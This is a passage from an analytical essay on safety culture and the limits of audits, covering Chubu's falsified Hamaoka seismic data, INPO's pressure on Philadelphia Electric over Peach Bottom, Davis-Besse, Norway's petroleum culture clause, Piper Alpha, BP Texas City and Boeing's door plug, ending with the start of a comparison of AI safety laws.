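Chubu's nuclear staff also falsified documents unrelated to the restart. In August 2026 the company admitted that staff had altered contractors' reports on the dismantling of Hamaoka's two oldest reactors, and some of them said they had wanted the work to match the plan. Jiji Press' *浜岡原発廃炉で不適切請求＝２４年度工事報告書を書き換え* puts the improper claims at about 800 million of the 1.1 billion yen that Chubu received for the fiscal 2024 work. According to the improvement plan, in these scandals and in a subsidiary's overcharging, people who discovered an error preferred consistency with existing plans to correcting it. This suggests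 that the habit predated the pressure of the review and extended beyond it.

Other utilities faced the same standards and similar costs, and 15 Japanese reactors have restarted. If strict review were enough to produce fraud, there would probably be more known cases. Another case emerged in 2020, when Japan Atomic Power was found to have altered a review document without telling the NRA. However, the Hamaoka application also looked sound until somebody reported it, so the small number of known cases is weak evidence that other applications are honest.

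### Whether the reform worked

A more favourable reading is that the reform worked as intended. Someone with inside knowledge could report to a regulator outside the industry ministry, and the regulator investigated, found proof and stopped the review. This happened before either reactor restarted, because the 2013 system required approval first. The NRA acted even though the company stood to lose heavily and the government wanted more reactors running.

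The old regulator had handled an earlier tip very differently. In 2000 a contractor's inspector told it that Tokyo Electric had falsified inspection records, and officials gave his name to the company. The public learned of the falsification only two years later, whereas in the Chubu case about eleven months passed between the tip and the announcement. In 2024 the NRA also refused to let Japan Atomic Power restart its Tsuruga 2 reactor because it could not rule out an active fault beneath the reactor.

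This reading is right about how the regulator handled the tip but too generous about the review, in which officials examined Chubu's ground motions for years and accepted them. *浜岡原子力発電所の不適切事案の調査報告書を読んで* (若杉, 2026) reports that the investigators' list of causes included features of the system that made cheating hard to discover. The exposure depended on one person, and nobody knows how many similar tips never arrive. It also does not show that Chubu's culture had improved, since staff were still covering up in 2025, when the NRA was already asking questions.

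Both readings can therefore be partly true. The stricter review increased the pressure on a company that already adjusted its records to fit its plans, and the independent regulator dealt with the result once it knew. But there was no routine check that did not depend on a whistleblower. In parliament on 24 November 2026, an opposition lawmaker asked the NRA to run its own calculations, and it declined, according to the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper, しんぶん赤旗, in *規制委が独自解析を/浜岡データ不正 辰巳議員要求/規制委は実施否定* (2026). A week later, Japanese media said that NRA officials had rated the case at the worst of four severity levels and would probably impose a penalty before the end of the year, as 张 (2026) reports in *日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为“最严重”级别*.

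Repeating every simulation would be expensive, but the NRA could ask every applicant for contractors' original reports on a random sample of assessments. This resembles the repeat measurements that made Gujarat's auditors more accurate, and at Chubu one such request achieved in four weeks what years of review meetings had not. Staff could try to avoid detection by instructing contractors orally, as Chubu's sometimes did, but they would then depend on the contractors to keep quiet as well.

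## Case histories: US nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Norwegian offshore oil

US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. INPO keeps its findings confidential and has no power to shut a plant, though it can embarrass executives. More than thirty years later, Japan's utilities copied it when they set up their own peer assessments after Fukushima. Norway's petroleum regulator took a very different approach in 2002. It made a sound safety culture a legal requirement, then chose not to enforce it.

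### How INPO puts pressure on executives

According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has an unusual set-up in which the utilities oversee it but have given it enough authority to press any of them to change. They did so because one company's failure affects all of them, which is why Joseph Rees titled his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*.

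Since INPO doesn't publish its evaluations, outsiders know its methods best from a case that became public. In January 1988 Austin, the president of Philadelphia Electric, sent the NRC a confidential letter in which INPO's president, Zack Pate, described three years of dealings with the company (Austin, 1988). An INPO team, which included people from other utilities, watched the work at a plant and recorded what it saw. Pate sent the chief executive some of the worst observations before the closing meeting, which the chief executive attended, and asked to discuss the overall grade with him in private. Grades then ran from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst, though the scale now stops at 4. A plant with a poor grade could expect a progress visit and an early return of the full team.

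Slides published by the think tank CSIS (2011) describe the same focus on senior executives. Chief executives and other senior executives sit on INPO's board, and INPO asks the chief executive to act, with the line managers in the room. Utilities help develop the standards, but INPO makes the final decision on them.

The grade can also cost money. Philadelphia Electric's insurer had made cover conditional on INPO sending it every evaluation of the company's reactors. The public never sees these evaluations, so it is useful for an insurer to read them, since it has its own capital at risk and no reason to be lenient with a client.

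INPO also manages the accreditation of training programmes for operators, technicians and engineers. An accrediting board can put a weak programme on probation. The NRC generally accepts accreditation as evidence that a programme meets the federal training rule, which gives a private standard some legal weight. Control-room operators also need individual federal licences.

Today INPO also monitors plants between visits. The American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026) describes a digital platform that tracks equipment performance, power history and the number of events. Managers can use it to compare their reactors with each other and with the rest of the industry. They can spot a failing pump early from such data, but are much less likely to notice that an operator has stopped asking questions.

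### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric's two-reactor Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania received many warnings. The table follows Pate's chronology, but the size of the 1986 fine comes from NRC records.

| Date | INPO | NRC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 1984 | Finds performance declining and tells the two top executives that supervision and accountability are weak | |
| December 1985 to January 1986 | Returns early, calls standards "unacceptably low" and gives the worst grade, 5 | |
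| April to June 1986 | Makes a progress visit, and Pate meets the executives over a control-rod error | Criticises the company's defensive managers and fines it $200,000 |
| October to November 1986 | Raises the grade to 4 | Its chairman meets the chief executive in private |
| March 1987 | | Orders the plant to shut down because operators have been sleeping on shift |
| September 1987 | Gives the grade 5 again | Rejects the company's claim that the problems are confined to the plant |

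INPO had understood the problem as early as January 1985, when its representative described "a pervasive unwillingness by managers and supervisors to confront, correct, counsel" their staff. Plant managers also avoided strong action because they expected their superiors to overturn it. Excessive deference by juniors was therefore only part of Peach Bottom's trouble. As at Korean Air, discipline on the job was poor and bad news did not travel up the hierarchy.

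The company's investigators later interviewed staff and contractors, who described video games, fights with rubber bands and paper balls, and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep. Virtually every control-room operator was accused of sleeping or inattention, although all of them held valid licences, as the Crossair pilots did.

Six General Electric engineers exposed the operators' conduct. Philadelphia Electric had hired them in late 1986 to work on the shifts and make the operators more professional. The operators resented them and once refused to let an engineer into the area around the controls. The engineers complained to Philadelphia Electric's managers without result, then went to the NRC. Because they worked beside the operators for months, they saw behaviour that the operators could have hidden from a visiting team. They could also speak up more easily than a junior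 operator because they worked for another company.

Until then, confidential pressure had failed for 27 months. The NRC's private meeting and its fine had not worked either, so INPO's lack of legal power was not the only reason for the failure. The shutdown didn't immediately change the executives' minds. The chief operating officer told Pate that a consultant had traced the problems to the plant alone. The next day, the president of the consulting firm told Pate that the problems originated in head office, and that he had made this clear to the company weeks earlier. In October 1987, at the closing meeting of another INPO visit, the chief executive asked in effect why INPO was telling him about these problems when the company had just reorganised.

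On 11 January 1988, Pate bypassed the executives and wrote to a committee of the board. He blamed a corporate culture that "down played, rejected, or ignored problems", and pointed out that operators and plant managers had lost their posts while nobody at head office had. He asked the company to send copies of the letter to its insurer, the plant's other owners and the NRC. In his covering note to the NRC on 29 January, Austin maintained that the letter raised no new substantive issues. He resigned five days later, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019). Later that year the NRC fined the company and some of its employees. The company's fine was the largest the NRC had ever imposed on a utility (NRC, 1988).

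The letter probably hastened Austin's departure, but the plant had already been shut for ten months, and the board might have replaced him anyway. INPO's clearer contribution was to insist that the trouble started at the top. Because this came from people who ran reactors themselves, it was harder for the board to dismiss as the view of ignorant outsiders.

Pate also objected to the extra checks the company had promised the NRC. They included a quality inspector on every shift, a larger quality department, a manager to track commitments, outside experts to advise the board, and groups to oversee some of the people doing this work. He thought some of the checks were necessary but that there were too many in total, because employees would conclude that top managers had no faith in their own supervisors. Bromley and Powell warned of this problem. INPO wanted new managers instead.

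By the end of January the company had hired 29 people from outside, 12 of them as managers or supervisors, put a veteran of the Navy's nuclear programme in charge of the site and formed new shift teams. Philadelphia Electric Company's *Plan for Restart of Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station* opens with a letter in which the chief executive names plant leadership and station culture as its main themes. Schein would expect these changes to matter, but announcing them is not evidence that the operators' assumptions changed.

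Twenty years later, a television station in New York obtained videos of guards asleep at the same plant. POGO (2007), a watchdog group, wrote to the NRC about them, and the plant's new owner, Exelon, dismissed the security contractor. The videos suggest that new leaders and record fines had not stopped everyone on the site from sleeping on duty, but they don't prove that the control-room reform had failed, because the guards were different people in a different job.

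### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. *Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Plant* (2004), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, the GAO, calls it the most serious safety issue at a US commercial reactor since Three Mile Island. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through almost 17 centimetres of carbon steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining, which was not designed to contain the pressure, was still holding it in.

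The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, had missed many signs of the corrosion. Nuclear Engineering International quotes the NRC's inspectors as finding that there was evidence of it at least as early as 1998. In 2001, after dangerous cracks had been found at other plants, the NRC recommended inspecting the nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to keep the reactor running until it was due to refuel the following spring. The NRC began preparing an order to shut the reactor down, then accepted a compromise date of 16 February 2002.

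Those whose job was to check the plant had mostly been reassuring:

- **The company's quality staff** complained in 1999 that managers did not find the real causes of problems, and senior managers did little about it. In 2000 the same department reported that workers had cleaned the reactor lid thoroughly. At a meeting transcribed by the NRC (2002), FirstEnergy's chief operating officer said it was obvious that the person responsible had never gone to look.
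- **The plant's independent safety engineers** were uneasy about postponing a modification near the lid. They asked whether it could happen sooner, but ended up agreeing to the delay.
- **The NRC's regional office** thought of Davis-Besse as a good performer, according to notes in the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force Meeting* (2002). Weeks after the discovery, the agency presented its rating for the previous year, which still placed the plant among the country's best, as the Union of Concerned Scientists (2011), a group critical of the NRC, points out.
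- **INPO** broadly agreed with the NRC about the plant in the early 1990s. The NRC compared the two sets of assessments in response to a campaign group and found them "in substantial agreement". INPO's grades from the years just before 2002 are confidential, so the public can't judge whether its visitors saw the danger.

Good ratings may have made Davis-Besse less safe. David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Schaefer (2002), in *Lessons Learned From Davis-Besse*, that the NRC had conceded paying the plant little attention because it was busy with other plants. Sending inspectors where there are known problems makes sense, but a plant that wrongly earns a high rating then gets fewer of the visits that could correct the rating.

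Careless work was only part of the problem. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* concluded that the event was preventable, and blamed the NRC and the industry as well as the plant. For ten years they had assumed that routine inspections would catch a leaking nozzle long before it did much damage. Some NRC staff knew of tests indicating that the acid could eat away about 10 centimetres of steel a year, fast enough to get through the lid in about 20 months. Refuelling stops at Davis-Besse were two years apart, so a plant could have followed the inspection programme faithfully and still found the leak too late. This gap between means and ends existed across the industry, and assessors who shared the industry's assumptions were badly placed to notice it.

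INPO's confidential report on the causes was leaked to the New York Times in November 2002. According to Schaefer, INPO concluded that the plant had put production ahead of safety, and warned that other utilities might be doing the same. According to the report, pressure to keep a plant running had contributed to all but one of the industry's significant reactor problems since 1993. Peer assessors had evidently recognised the pattern but had not stopped it. In 2004, 25 years after its founding, INPO set out what it expected of the industry in *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture*.

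The Davis-Besse reactor stayed shut for two years. FirstEnergy paid a record $34 million in fines for withholding information from the government, and courts convicted two former employees, according to the Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy acted appropriately over Davis-Besse event, NRC says* (2010). The NRC's *Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident* reports that the company had to replace the reactor lid and change the plant's safety culture before restarting.

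At the 2002 meeting, the regulator tried to keep this from becoming a formality. FirstEnergy proposed to take every group of employees through the history of the corrosion, explain what each group could have done and finish with a test. The chairman, Jack Grobe, replied that people could pass such a test, but that he would remain very concerned until the company assessed them against the standards. The company promised to schedule managers to observe supervisors at work and to analyse what they saw. Its existing leadership course gave no reason to rely on teaching, because Davis-Besse had not held a single class the year before.

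In 2010 workers again found cracked nozzles at Davis-Besse. This time the NRC attributed them to premature ageing of the metal in an unusually hot reactor, and judged that the company had acted appropriately. This is modest evidence of better practice, though staff there knew the whole industry was watching this component.

### Whether US plants became safer

American reactors became more reliable. According to the US Energy Information Administration, they produced about 56 per cent of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 88 per cent in 2000. A reactor that keeps breaking down can't reach 88 per cent, so the rise reflects better maintenance and fewer operating errors.

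It is impossible to say how much of this INPO achieved, because every nuclear utility joined at about the same time, leaving no comparison group. Other changes may also have contributed. The NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, weak plants closed, and changes in electricity markets in the 1990s gave owners a stronger reason to avoid stoppages.

Output is also a poor measure of safety culture. Every week that FirstEnergy postponed its nozzle inspection improved Davis-Besse's production figures. A good plant has fewer breakdowns, which raises output, but it is also more willing to shut down over safety concerns, which lowers it.

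There is better evidence that strong intervention can improve safety culture at individual plants. The Union of Concerned Scientists credits pressure from the NRC's rating scheme with making the owner of the Palo Verde plant in Arizona reverse a decline. Its *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) says more broadly that the agency has "successfully required so many plant owners" to restore a positive safety culture. The group was criticising the NRC at the time for mistrust among the agency's own staff, so it had no reason to favour the agency. But its judgement rests on a series of cases, with no comparison to similar plants where the NRC did not intervene.

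### Norway's legal requirement

The Norwegian clause dates from August 2001 and took effect in 2002. It required companies to promote a sound health, safety and environment (HSE) culture that would help ensure that "everyone who takes part in petroleum activities takes on responsibility". *HSE and Culture*, a booklet from the petroleum regulator, now called Havtil, reproduces the original text. The regulator left each company to decide what a sound culture was, in keeping with the Norwegian practice of setting goals and letting companies choose the means.

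Norwegian officials wanted the safety culture clause to make companies examine how management decisions, contracts and working conditions affected safety. The companies mostly focused on the word "everyone" and emphasised individual responsibility instead. In *Regulating the Intangible*, by Antonsen and colleagues, one official recalls consultants selling staff surveys as a complete answer, and T-shirts with the slogan "I am responsible for safety here". Another official had expected the clause to be "food for the consultants".

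The regulator's investigators had encouraged this reading. In November 2002 two containers crushed a worker to death on an offshore installation. According to Bye and colleagues, the investigators took widespread rule-breaking as proof of a poor HSE culture, declared that culture a breach of the new clause, and also listed it among the causes of the rule-breaking. This circular argument gave companies a reason to buy programmes that made workers follow the rules.

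Officials told Bye and colleagues that mentions of culture in accident reports had made headlines and that one company's share price then fell. Companies and unions accused the regulator of exaggerating, and the unions took one report as an insult to their members. After that, the regulator used the word "culture" very sparingly. Its decision not to base orders on the clause therefore came partly from principle and partly from this dispute. Investigators considered invoking the clause after three incidents in 2012 and 2013 but decided against it each time.

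In 2011 the regulator rewrote the text and dropped "everyone". Companies now had to encourage a sound culture through "continuous work to reduce risk". The new guidance added that culture is not an individual quality and that managers' behaviour is a key part of it. On paper, the change corrected the companies' misreading, but *Regulating the Intangible* does not report whether they then replaced their programmes.

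### What the Norwegian studies found

Antonsen and colleagues interviewed eight people from the regulator and 13 from the industry, none of them front-line workers. They chose people who knew about the clause and asked them to look back over a decade. The interviews lasted about an hour and covered the clause's introduction and the culture programmes of three oil companies. People who helped to create a rule, or built a programme around it, have some reason to remember it as useful. The researchers tried to allow for this by comparing the accounts with documents and earlier research.

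The main finding is that the clause let officials ask top managers new questions, including how business decisions affected safety. One official complained that safety staff kept bringing top managers the risk analysis of a valve, when those managers needed to see the consequences of decisions that seemed unrelated to safety.

The clause also changed the regulator. Its engineers had found the idea of culture vague, and a colleague feared they would turn it into a checklist, but they did not. One engineer who had taken a long time to see the point now said he could defend the clause "from here to eternity", though he hoped nobody would ever use it as the legal basis for a decision.

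Karlsen and Valen (2011), by contrast, doubted the industry's claim to world-class safety, which the regulator had publicly disputed. They described the clause more as political rhetoric and window dressing than as a basis for real regulation. Le Coze and Wiig (2013) reported from six interviews that the regulator's inspectors were confused about how to use the clause in audits and investigations.

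Kringen (2008), in *Culture and Control*, had the closest view because the regulator let him take part in its work. According to Antonsen and colleagues' summary of his research, the effort to promote HSE culture eventually faded, partly because nobody had worked out how the concept fitted with the existing rules. Kringen also thought the effort had given people a chance to reflect and air different views. His material dates from 2005 and 2006, so he saw the campaign fade but not how officials later used the clause.

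Both accounts can be true if the campaign failed but the clause still gave people grounds to ask awkward questions. The regulator's next step gives the sceptics some support. From 2011 it promoted "barrier management", which requires companies to check that each defence against an accident works, including the people and procedures it depends on. Officials told Bye and colleagues that companies found this easier to understand because it contained concrete requirements. The officials had turned much of what they meant by culture into things an inspector can examine, which is roughly what Grote and Weichbrodt recommended.

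Nobody has shown that the clause reduced accidents. Edwin, Nilsen and Albrechtsen (2021) report that Norway's petroleum industry has a clearly lower rate of fatal accidents than its construction industry, but the industries differ in their work, money and firm size. *Health, Safety and Environment Culture in the Petroleum Industry in Norway*, a thesis on one company, links injuries to management style and trust in the manager. This suggests that officials were right to care more about managers than about slogans, but it does not show that their clause improved management style or trust.

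### Private pressure and public dialogue

American and Norwegian companies first responded to criticism of their culture by passing it down the hierarchy. Philadelphia Electric blamed its operators, and Norwegian oil companies printed T-shirts for their workers. In both countries, outsiders had to insist that executives were part of the problem. INPO could do this from the start because it delivered its findings to the chief executive in person. Norway's regulator took years to make the point clear because the text it had published was easier to read as being about workers.

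The two systems differ most in what happens to a company that doesn't act on what it is told. A US plant can lose its grade, its insurer's goodwill and, if the NRC agrees, its income. The Norwegian regulator can punish breaches of its other rules, so its dialogue with companies is not between equals, a point that Forseth and Rosness examine in *Dialogue in asymmetrical power relations*. But a company faces no order for answering politely and leaving its culture unchanged. Norwegian companies had less reason than Philadelphia Electric to change their culture or to pretend to the regulator that they had.

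Publicity also had different effects in the two cases. Pate's letter blamed executives by position and gave three years of evidence, and the president resigned soon after it reached the NRC. The Norwegian accident reports blamed a "culture", which workers took to mean themselves, and the regulator retreated. An accusation that identifies decisions and the people responsible for them is harder to turn into a dispute about whether workers have been insulted. But it requires years of evidence, which a regulator investigating a single accident seldom has.

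National attitudes to hierarchy probably explain little of this contrast, since Norway's power distance score of 31 is only nine points below that of the United States. The role of unions is a more concrete difference. Norwegian unions sit with companies and officials in permanent safety forums, so workers can reach the regulator without going through their managers. At Peach Bottom, contractors had to go against the people they worked with to be heard in the same way. A country that copied Norway's clause without the forums might get little more than surveys and slogans.

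## Accident reports on organisations that had passed their audits

The Davis-Besse nuclear plant had one of the best safety ratings in the United States while acid was eating through its reactor lid. Investigators have also found dangerous work on an oil platform, in a refinery and in an aircraft factory where checks had given reassuring results. Their reports show how auditors come to overlook a danger, but they do not show how often this happens.

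### The permits on Piper Alpha

On the evening of 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, an Occidental Petroleum platform in the British North Sea, started a pump that colleagues had shut down for maintenance. They did not know that someone had removed a safety valve from the pump's pipework and loosely fitted a plate over the opening. Light hydrocarbons leaked out and exploded. The fires that followed destroyed the platform, and 167 people died.

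A permit-to-work system should have prevented this. Supervisors needed a written permit for each job and had to return it in person to an operator, who was supposed to inspect the site before signing it off. The pump and the valve had separate permits, with no cross-reference between them. According to the Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), a public inquiry under Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, found that supervisors often left permits on the control-room desk, operators signed off jobs they had not inspected, and signatures and gas-test results were often missing. Rae, who worked on the platform, told a National Academies workshop that he sometimes found nobody in the control room when he went for a signature, and had a coffee until an operator came back.

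Government inspectors visited the platform in June 1987 and again in June 1988, weeks before the disaster. They checked a sample of items to judge the safety of the whole platform. Vielvoye (1990), writing in the Oil & Gas Journal, quotes Cullen's verdict that the inspections were "superficial to the point of being little use". Cullen blamed understaffing and poor guidance, but also doubted whether this type of inspection could ever show how well an operator managed safety. However, according to the energy secretary's statement in Hansard (1990), the inspectors had found a number of deficiencies, and Occidental had been successfully prosecuted over some of them.

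The company's lead safety operator monitored the permit system and reported no problems, which managers took as proof that it worked. They had reasons to doubt it. A senior maintenance technician had raised concerns about permits at headquarters earlier that year. Nine months before the disaster, a rigger had died after the night shift improvised a lifting job without an additional permit. In a 2018 speech, Cullen recalled that the company's inquiry into this death did not examine how maintenance staff handed over between shifts, and that the resulting measures had no lasting effect on practice.

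The inspectors could have found much of the evidence in the paperwork, without watching the work. An inspector with time to read a stack of permits could have noticed the missing signatures, and the drill records showed only 13 evacuation drills in six months, when the rules required one a week. Cullen called the deficiencies that the inspectors missed "clear cut and readily ascertainable".

Cullen's remedy relied heavily on more auditing. Operators would have to audit their own management systems and submit a "safety case", a document showing that they could control major hazards. A new regulator would then review some of those audits.

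### The injury rate at Texas City

BP was already auditing its own safety management at its Texas City refinery when an explosion there on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured more than 170. At the urging of the Chemical Safety Board, a federal investigating agency, BP set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The panel examined safety culture and oversight at all five of BP's US refineries, but did not investigate the causes of the explosion.

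The panel's main criticism was that BP's managers took improving injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable too. Injury rates reflect personal safety, which covers slips, falls and vehicle accidents that usually hurt one person at a time. Process safety covers leaks, corrosion and excess pressure, which can kill many people at once. The refining division's performance report for 2005 tracked eight measures, four on injuries and driving and four on the environment. At Texas City, the number of escapes of substances from equipment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Injury rates were a poor guide to explosions, as deck injuries on Norwegian passenger ships were to groundings.

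Auditors visited each refinery every three years. They spent 60 to 70 per cent of their time checking compliance in the field and talked mostly to operators, maintenance workers and others close to the equipment. Even so, BP's investigation found that audits at Texas City had focused on documented systems instead of actual practices, such as whether people followed procedures. The two accounts are compatible, because an auditor can be in the field and still ask only whether the required system exists. BP wanted auditors with at least ten years' experience but did not require any of it to be in auditing.

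The auditors did record some of the danger. After BP acquired the refinery in a 1999 merger, BP's chief executive ordered the company's refineries to cut fixed spending by 25 per cent. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board lists internal safety audits among the documents that detail the effects of the cuts.

The panel also surveyed the workforce and found that operators were more sceptical than their managers at every refinery. The gap was widest at Toledo on the thoroughness of investigations and at Whiting on the reporting of minor incidents.

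| Refinery | Doubt that process safety issues get a thorough investigation: operators / operations managers | Say workers don't bother to report minor incidents: operators / operations managers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cherry Point | 3% / 2% | 18% / 3% |
| Carson | 12% / 2% | 35% / 20% |
| Whiting | 13% / 7% | 37% / 17% |
| Texas City | 27% / 11% | 47% / 29% |
| Toledo | 36% / 5% | 44% / 26% |

### Boeing's missing bolts

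On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a Boeing 737 minutes after the plane left Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries. In June 2025 the National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the four bolts that should have secured the plug were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug in September 2023 to allow rivet repairs, and nobody put the bolts back.

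Boeing's procedure required a record whenever workers removed a part, and this record would have triggered an inspection after they refitted it. Nobody made one for the door plug, so the inspectors did not know an inspection was needed. Checks that follow Power's audit trail all miss work that nobody recorded. The accident board blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight. It also criticised the FAA, whose audits had not identified repeated breaches of the same procedure or made Boeing deal with them. Problems with the procedure went back at least ten years.

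After two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, Congress ordered a separate expert panel to review Boeing's safety culture. The panel began its review in early 2023, read more than 4,000 pages of company documents and conducted over 250 interviews. In February 2024 it reported that Boeing's written safety management procedures reflected international and FAA frameworks, but that there was a disconnect between senior managers and other employees on safety culture. Some employees doubted that they could report problems without retaliation. Managers could still influence the pay of the Boeing employees who certify aircraft on the FAA's behalf.

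After the door-plug accident, the FAA spent six weeks auditing 737 production. According to the New York Times, Boeing failed 33 of 89 checks. Work at the factory is unlikely to have deteriorated so much within weeks, so the FAA was probably looking harder than before. In September 2025 it proposed fines of $3.1 million for violations around the time of the accident. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague to approve a 737 the colleague had judged non-compliant, so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule. A month later the FAA let Boeing increase 737 production from 38 to 42 aircraft a month. The increase suggests that FAA inspectors had seen production improve, but not necessarily that employees had become less afraid to object.

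### Audits at three ordinary companies

For *Auditing Industrial Safety Management*, Bjelle and Sydnes watched audits at three Norwegian companies and interviewed ten company employees and three auditors. They had not chosen the companies because of a disaster. Norwegian law requires many industrial companies to keep their own emergency teams to deal with fires, injuries and toxic leaks until the public services arrive. An industry-funded body authorised by the government audits these teams.

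The companies managed emergencies mainly by experience. New team members learned from older colleagues, who knew things that weren't written down, such as who was good at what. Two companies had no emergency plan for their teams, and the third had an outdated one. The auditor looked at documents, conducted interviews and inspected the site, but spent most of the interview time with managers and mostly discussed the formal system. The audits did not include a live exercise. Employees at two of the companies admitted having shown auditors false documents in the past, such as emergency plans.

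On Piper Alpha, practice was worse than the written procedure. The Norwegian employees thought their practice was better than their documents, and one of them said papers would not save anyone in an emergency. The auditor correctly found the documents deficient. The employees may have been right about their practice, but experienced staff can be confident and wrong, and nobody, including the auditor and the researchers, tested whether the teams could put out a fire.

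### Whether an audit can capture complex work

In *Is it time, in the process industry, to question the limits*, Le Coze and Dupré (2012) argue that such gaps are built into audits of management systems. These audits concentrate on processes, procedures and records, and leave out the technology, how people interact with control screens, power relations between staff, and market pressure. They also treat each part of the system separately, so auditors may approve training records and supplier contracts without noticing that a change in one has undermined the other.

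The researchers' main evidence is fieldwork in the chemical industry. At one site, a new director had arrived, a younger engineer had replaced an experienced safety manager, and the policies on subcontracting, training and recruitment had changed. The company's audits mentioned none of this, although the researchers learned about it within days by asking people open questions. Staff told them that after a few years everyone knows which answers satisfy an auditor.

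This is a strong argument against one kind of audit, but not against sending in outsiders. The engineers whom Le Coze and Dupré interviewed liked visits from experienced colleagues at other sites, who went straight to the important problems. The INPO assessors who watched the work at Peach Bottom also understood what was wrong there. But two researchers doing open-ended fieldwork may come away with different impressions, which makes it a poor basis for a penalty, and Le Coze and Dupré do not show that it predicts accidents better than an audit does.

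### How warnings get lost

Auditors can examine only a small part of a plant, and documents are the easiest thing to check because they are always available. Dangerous activities such as start-ups are rare and seldom coincide with a visit. *The process safety audit* (Allford) reports a survey of large European companies in which most let the audit team decide what to sample, and only some chose at random. Auditors also have little time. *Piper Alpha lessons for life cycle safety management* (Wallace, 1990) describes a yearly offshore audit in which senior managers spent 24 hours on each installation. At Muan airport, officials checked the new antenna's radio signal but not the concrete beneath it.

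Advance notice probably mattered less than the other weaknesses in these three cases. It does give a company time to prepare, and the Norwegian companies sent in their documents beforehand. Allford mentions only one company that carried out unannounced audits, and even that one gave 24 hours' notice. But a company cannot replace corroded sprinkler pipes in the week before a visit, and in a Danish hospital trial, unannounced visits were no better than announced ones at detecting problems.

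Companies often record an auditor's findings as closed before fixing the problems. The Norwegian auditors usually accepted documents describing the planned correction and returned within a year only in serious cases. Two employees at one company said that problems from an audit three years earlier were still unresolved. The Baker panel found that BP's auditors reported the same faults repeatedly, especially overdue equipment inspections. Texas City had 1,788 overdue inspections in 2004 and 133 in 2005, so BP could evidently reduce the backlog once it had to. A 1983 audit of Piper Alpha advised against the practice of switching the fire pumps to manual whenever divers were in the water, but staff continued it. On the night of the disaster, nobody could reach the pumps to start them.

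Bad news also gets weaker as it moves up an organisation, even if nobody lies. BP combined its refineries' figures at each level, so the formal reports that reached the head of refining and marketing no longer showed the refineries separately. In the company that Le Coze and Dupré studied, head office used audits to rank its sites, while safety engineers at the sites doubted the audits' quality. Companies use audits partly to make up for junior staff who stay silent, but audit findings have to pass through the same hierarchy as a junior's complaint.

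Finally, auditors may depend on the organisation they audit. BP's auditors were its own employees. In Norway, one employee thought the auditor had used the findings to sell the auditing body's courses. Auditors in Gujarat became much more accurate when the plants no longer chose and paid them. BP also paid for the Baker panel, as the Chemical Safety Board acknowledged in *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt*, but the panel still criticised BP's board and executives. Unlike ordinary auditors, who write for the client, its members knew that the public would read their report, and they had reputations to protect.

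### Selection and hindsight

All these weaknesses are plausible, but accident reports cannot show how much harm they do. If 1,000 plants each had a hidden fault with a one-in-ten chance of causing a disaster, about 100 disasters would follow without audits. If auditors found 900 of the faults and the plants repaired them, there would be about ten. If they found only 100, there would be about 90. In both cases, every inquiry would conclude that the auditors had missed the fault, so the reports would not show whether auditing had prevented 90 disasters or ten.

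The Baker panel's consultants may have prevented a disaster in March 2006, when they discovered that pressure had built up beneath several relief valves on a processing tower at the Whiting refinery. The pressure could have stopped the valves from protecting the tower. Operators had recorded the problem in their logs for two years, and BP corrected it promptly once the consultants reported it. If the tower had exploded first, those logs would probably have appeared in an accident report as a warning that the auditors missed.

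Hindsight is a different problem. Investigators know the outcome, so they can easily pick out the warnings that mattered from the many that did not. Le Coze and Dupré cite the psychologist Nick Pidgeon's observation that the background conditions of disasters exist in any modern organisation, successful or not. At BP, for example, the panel found serious weaknesses at all five refineries, and Toledo's operators had less confidence in safety investigations than those at Texas City. If the explosion had happened at Toledo instead of Texas City, an investigator could have explained it just as convincingly. However, five refineries are too few to show that these weaknesses make no difference, and a badly run plant can avoid disaster for decades by luck.

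Evidence from before an accident is less likely to be distorted by hindsight. BP's records of leaks date from before the explosion, and Boeing's expert panel started work almost a year before the door plug blew out. In 1986, consultants warned Occidental that a high-pressure gas fire on Piper Alpha would be almost impossible to fight. Even so, investigators choose which documents to highlight, and managers may also have received warnings about disasters that never happened.

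Accident reports can still refute the belief that passing an audit proves an organisation safe, since one counterexample is enough. They can also show that a danger was visible to anyone who looked, as the missing signatures on Piper Alpha were, and trace who knew about it and where the warning stopped being passed on. To estimate how often auditors miss such dangers, a regulator would have to send a second team to a random sample of plants that had just passed.

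## What outside standards ask of AI developers, and how the companies have behaved

Frontier AI developers face some of the same demands as airlines and refineries, but the rules are new. The European Union's AI Act covers the most capable models, and a voluntary code sets out one way to comply with it. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws. As of December 2026, only the EU act and California's law apply. New York's law starts on 1 January 2027, and Illinois will not require independent audits until 2028.

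### What each law or code requires

| | EU code of practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status | Voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding | In force | In force from January 2027 | In force from January 2027, with framework and audit from 2028 |
| Documents | A safety framework, and a report on each model for the regulator | A public framework, and a public report on each new model | As in California | As in California |
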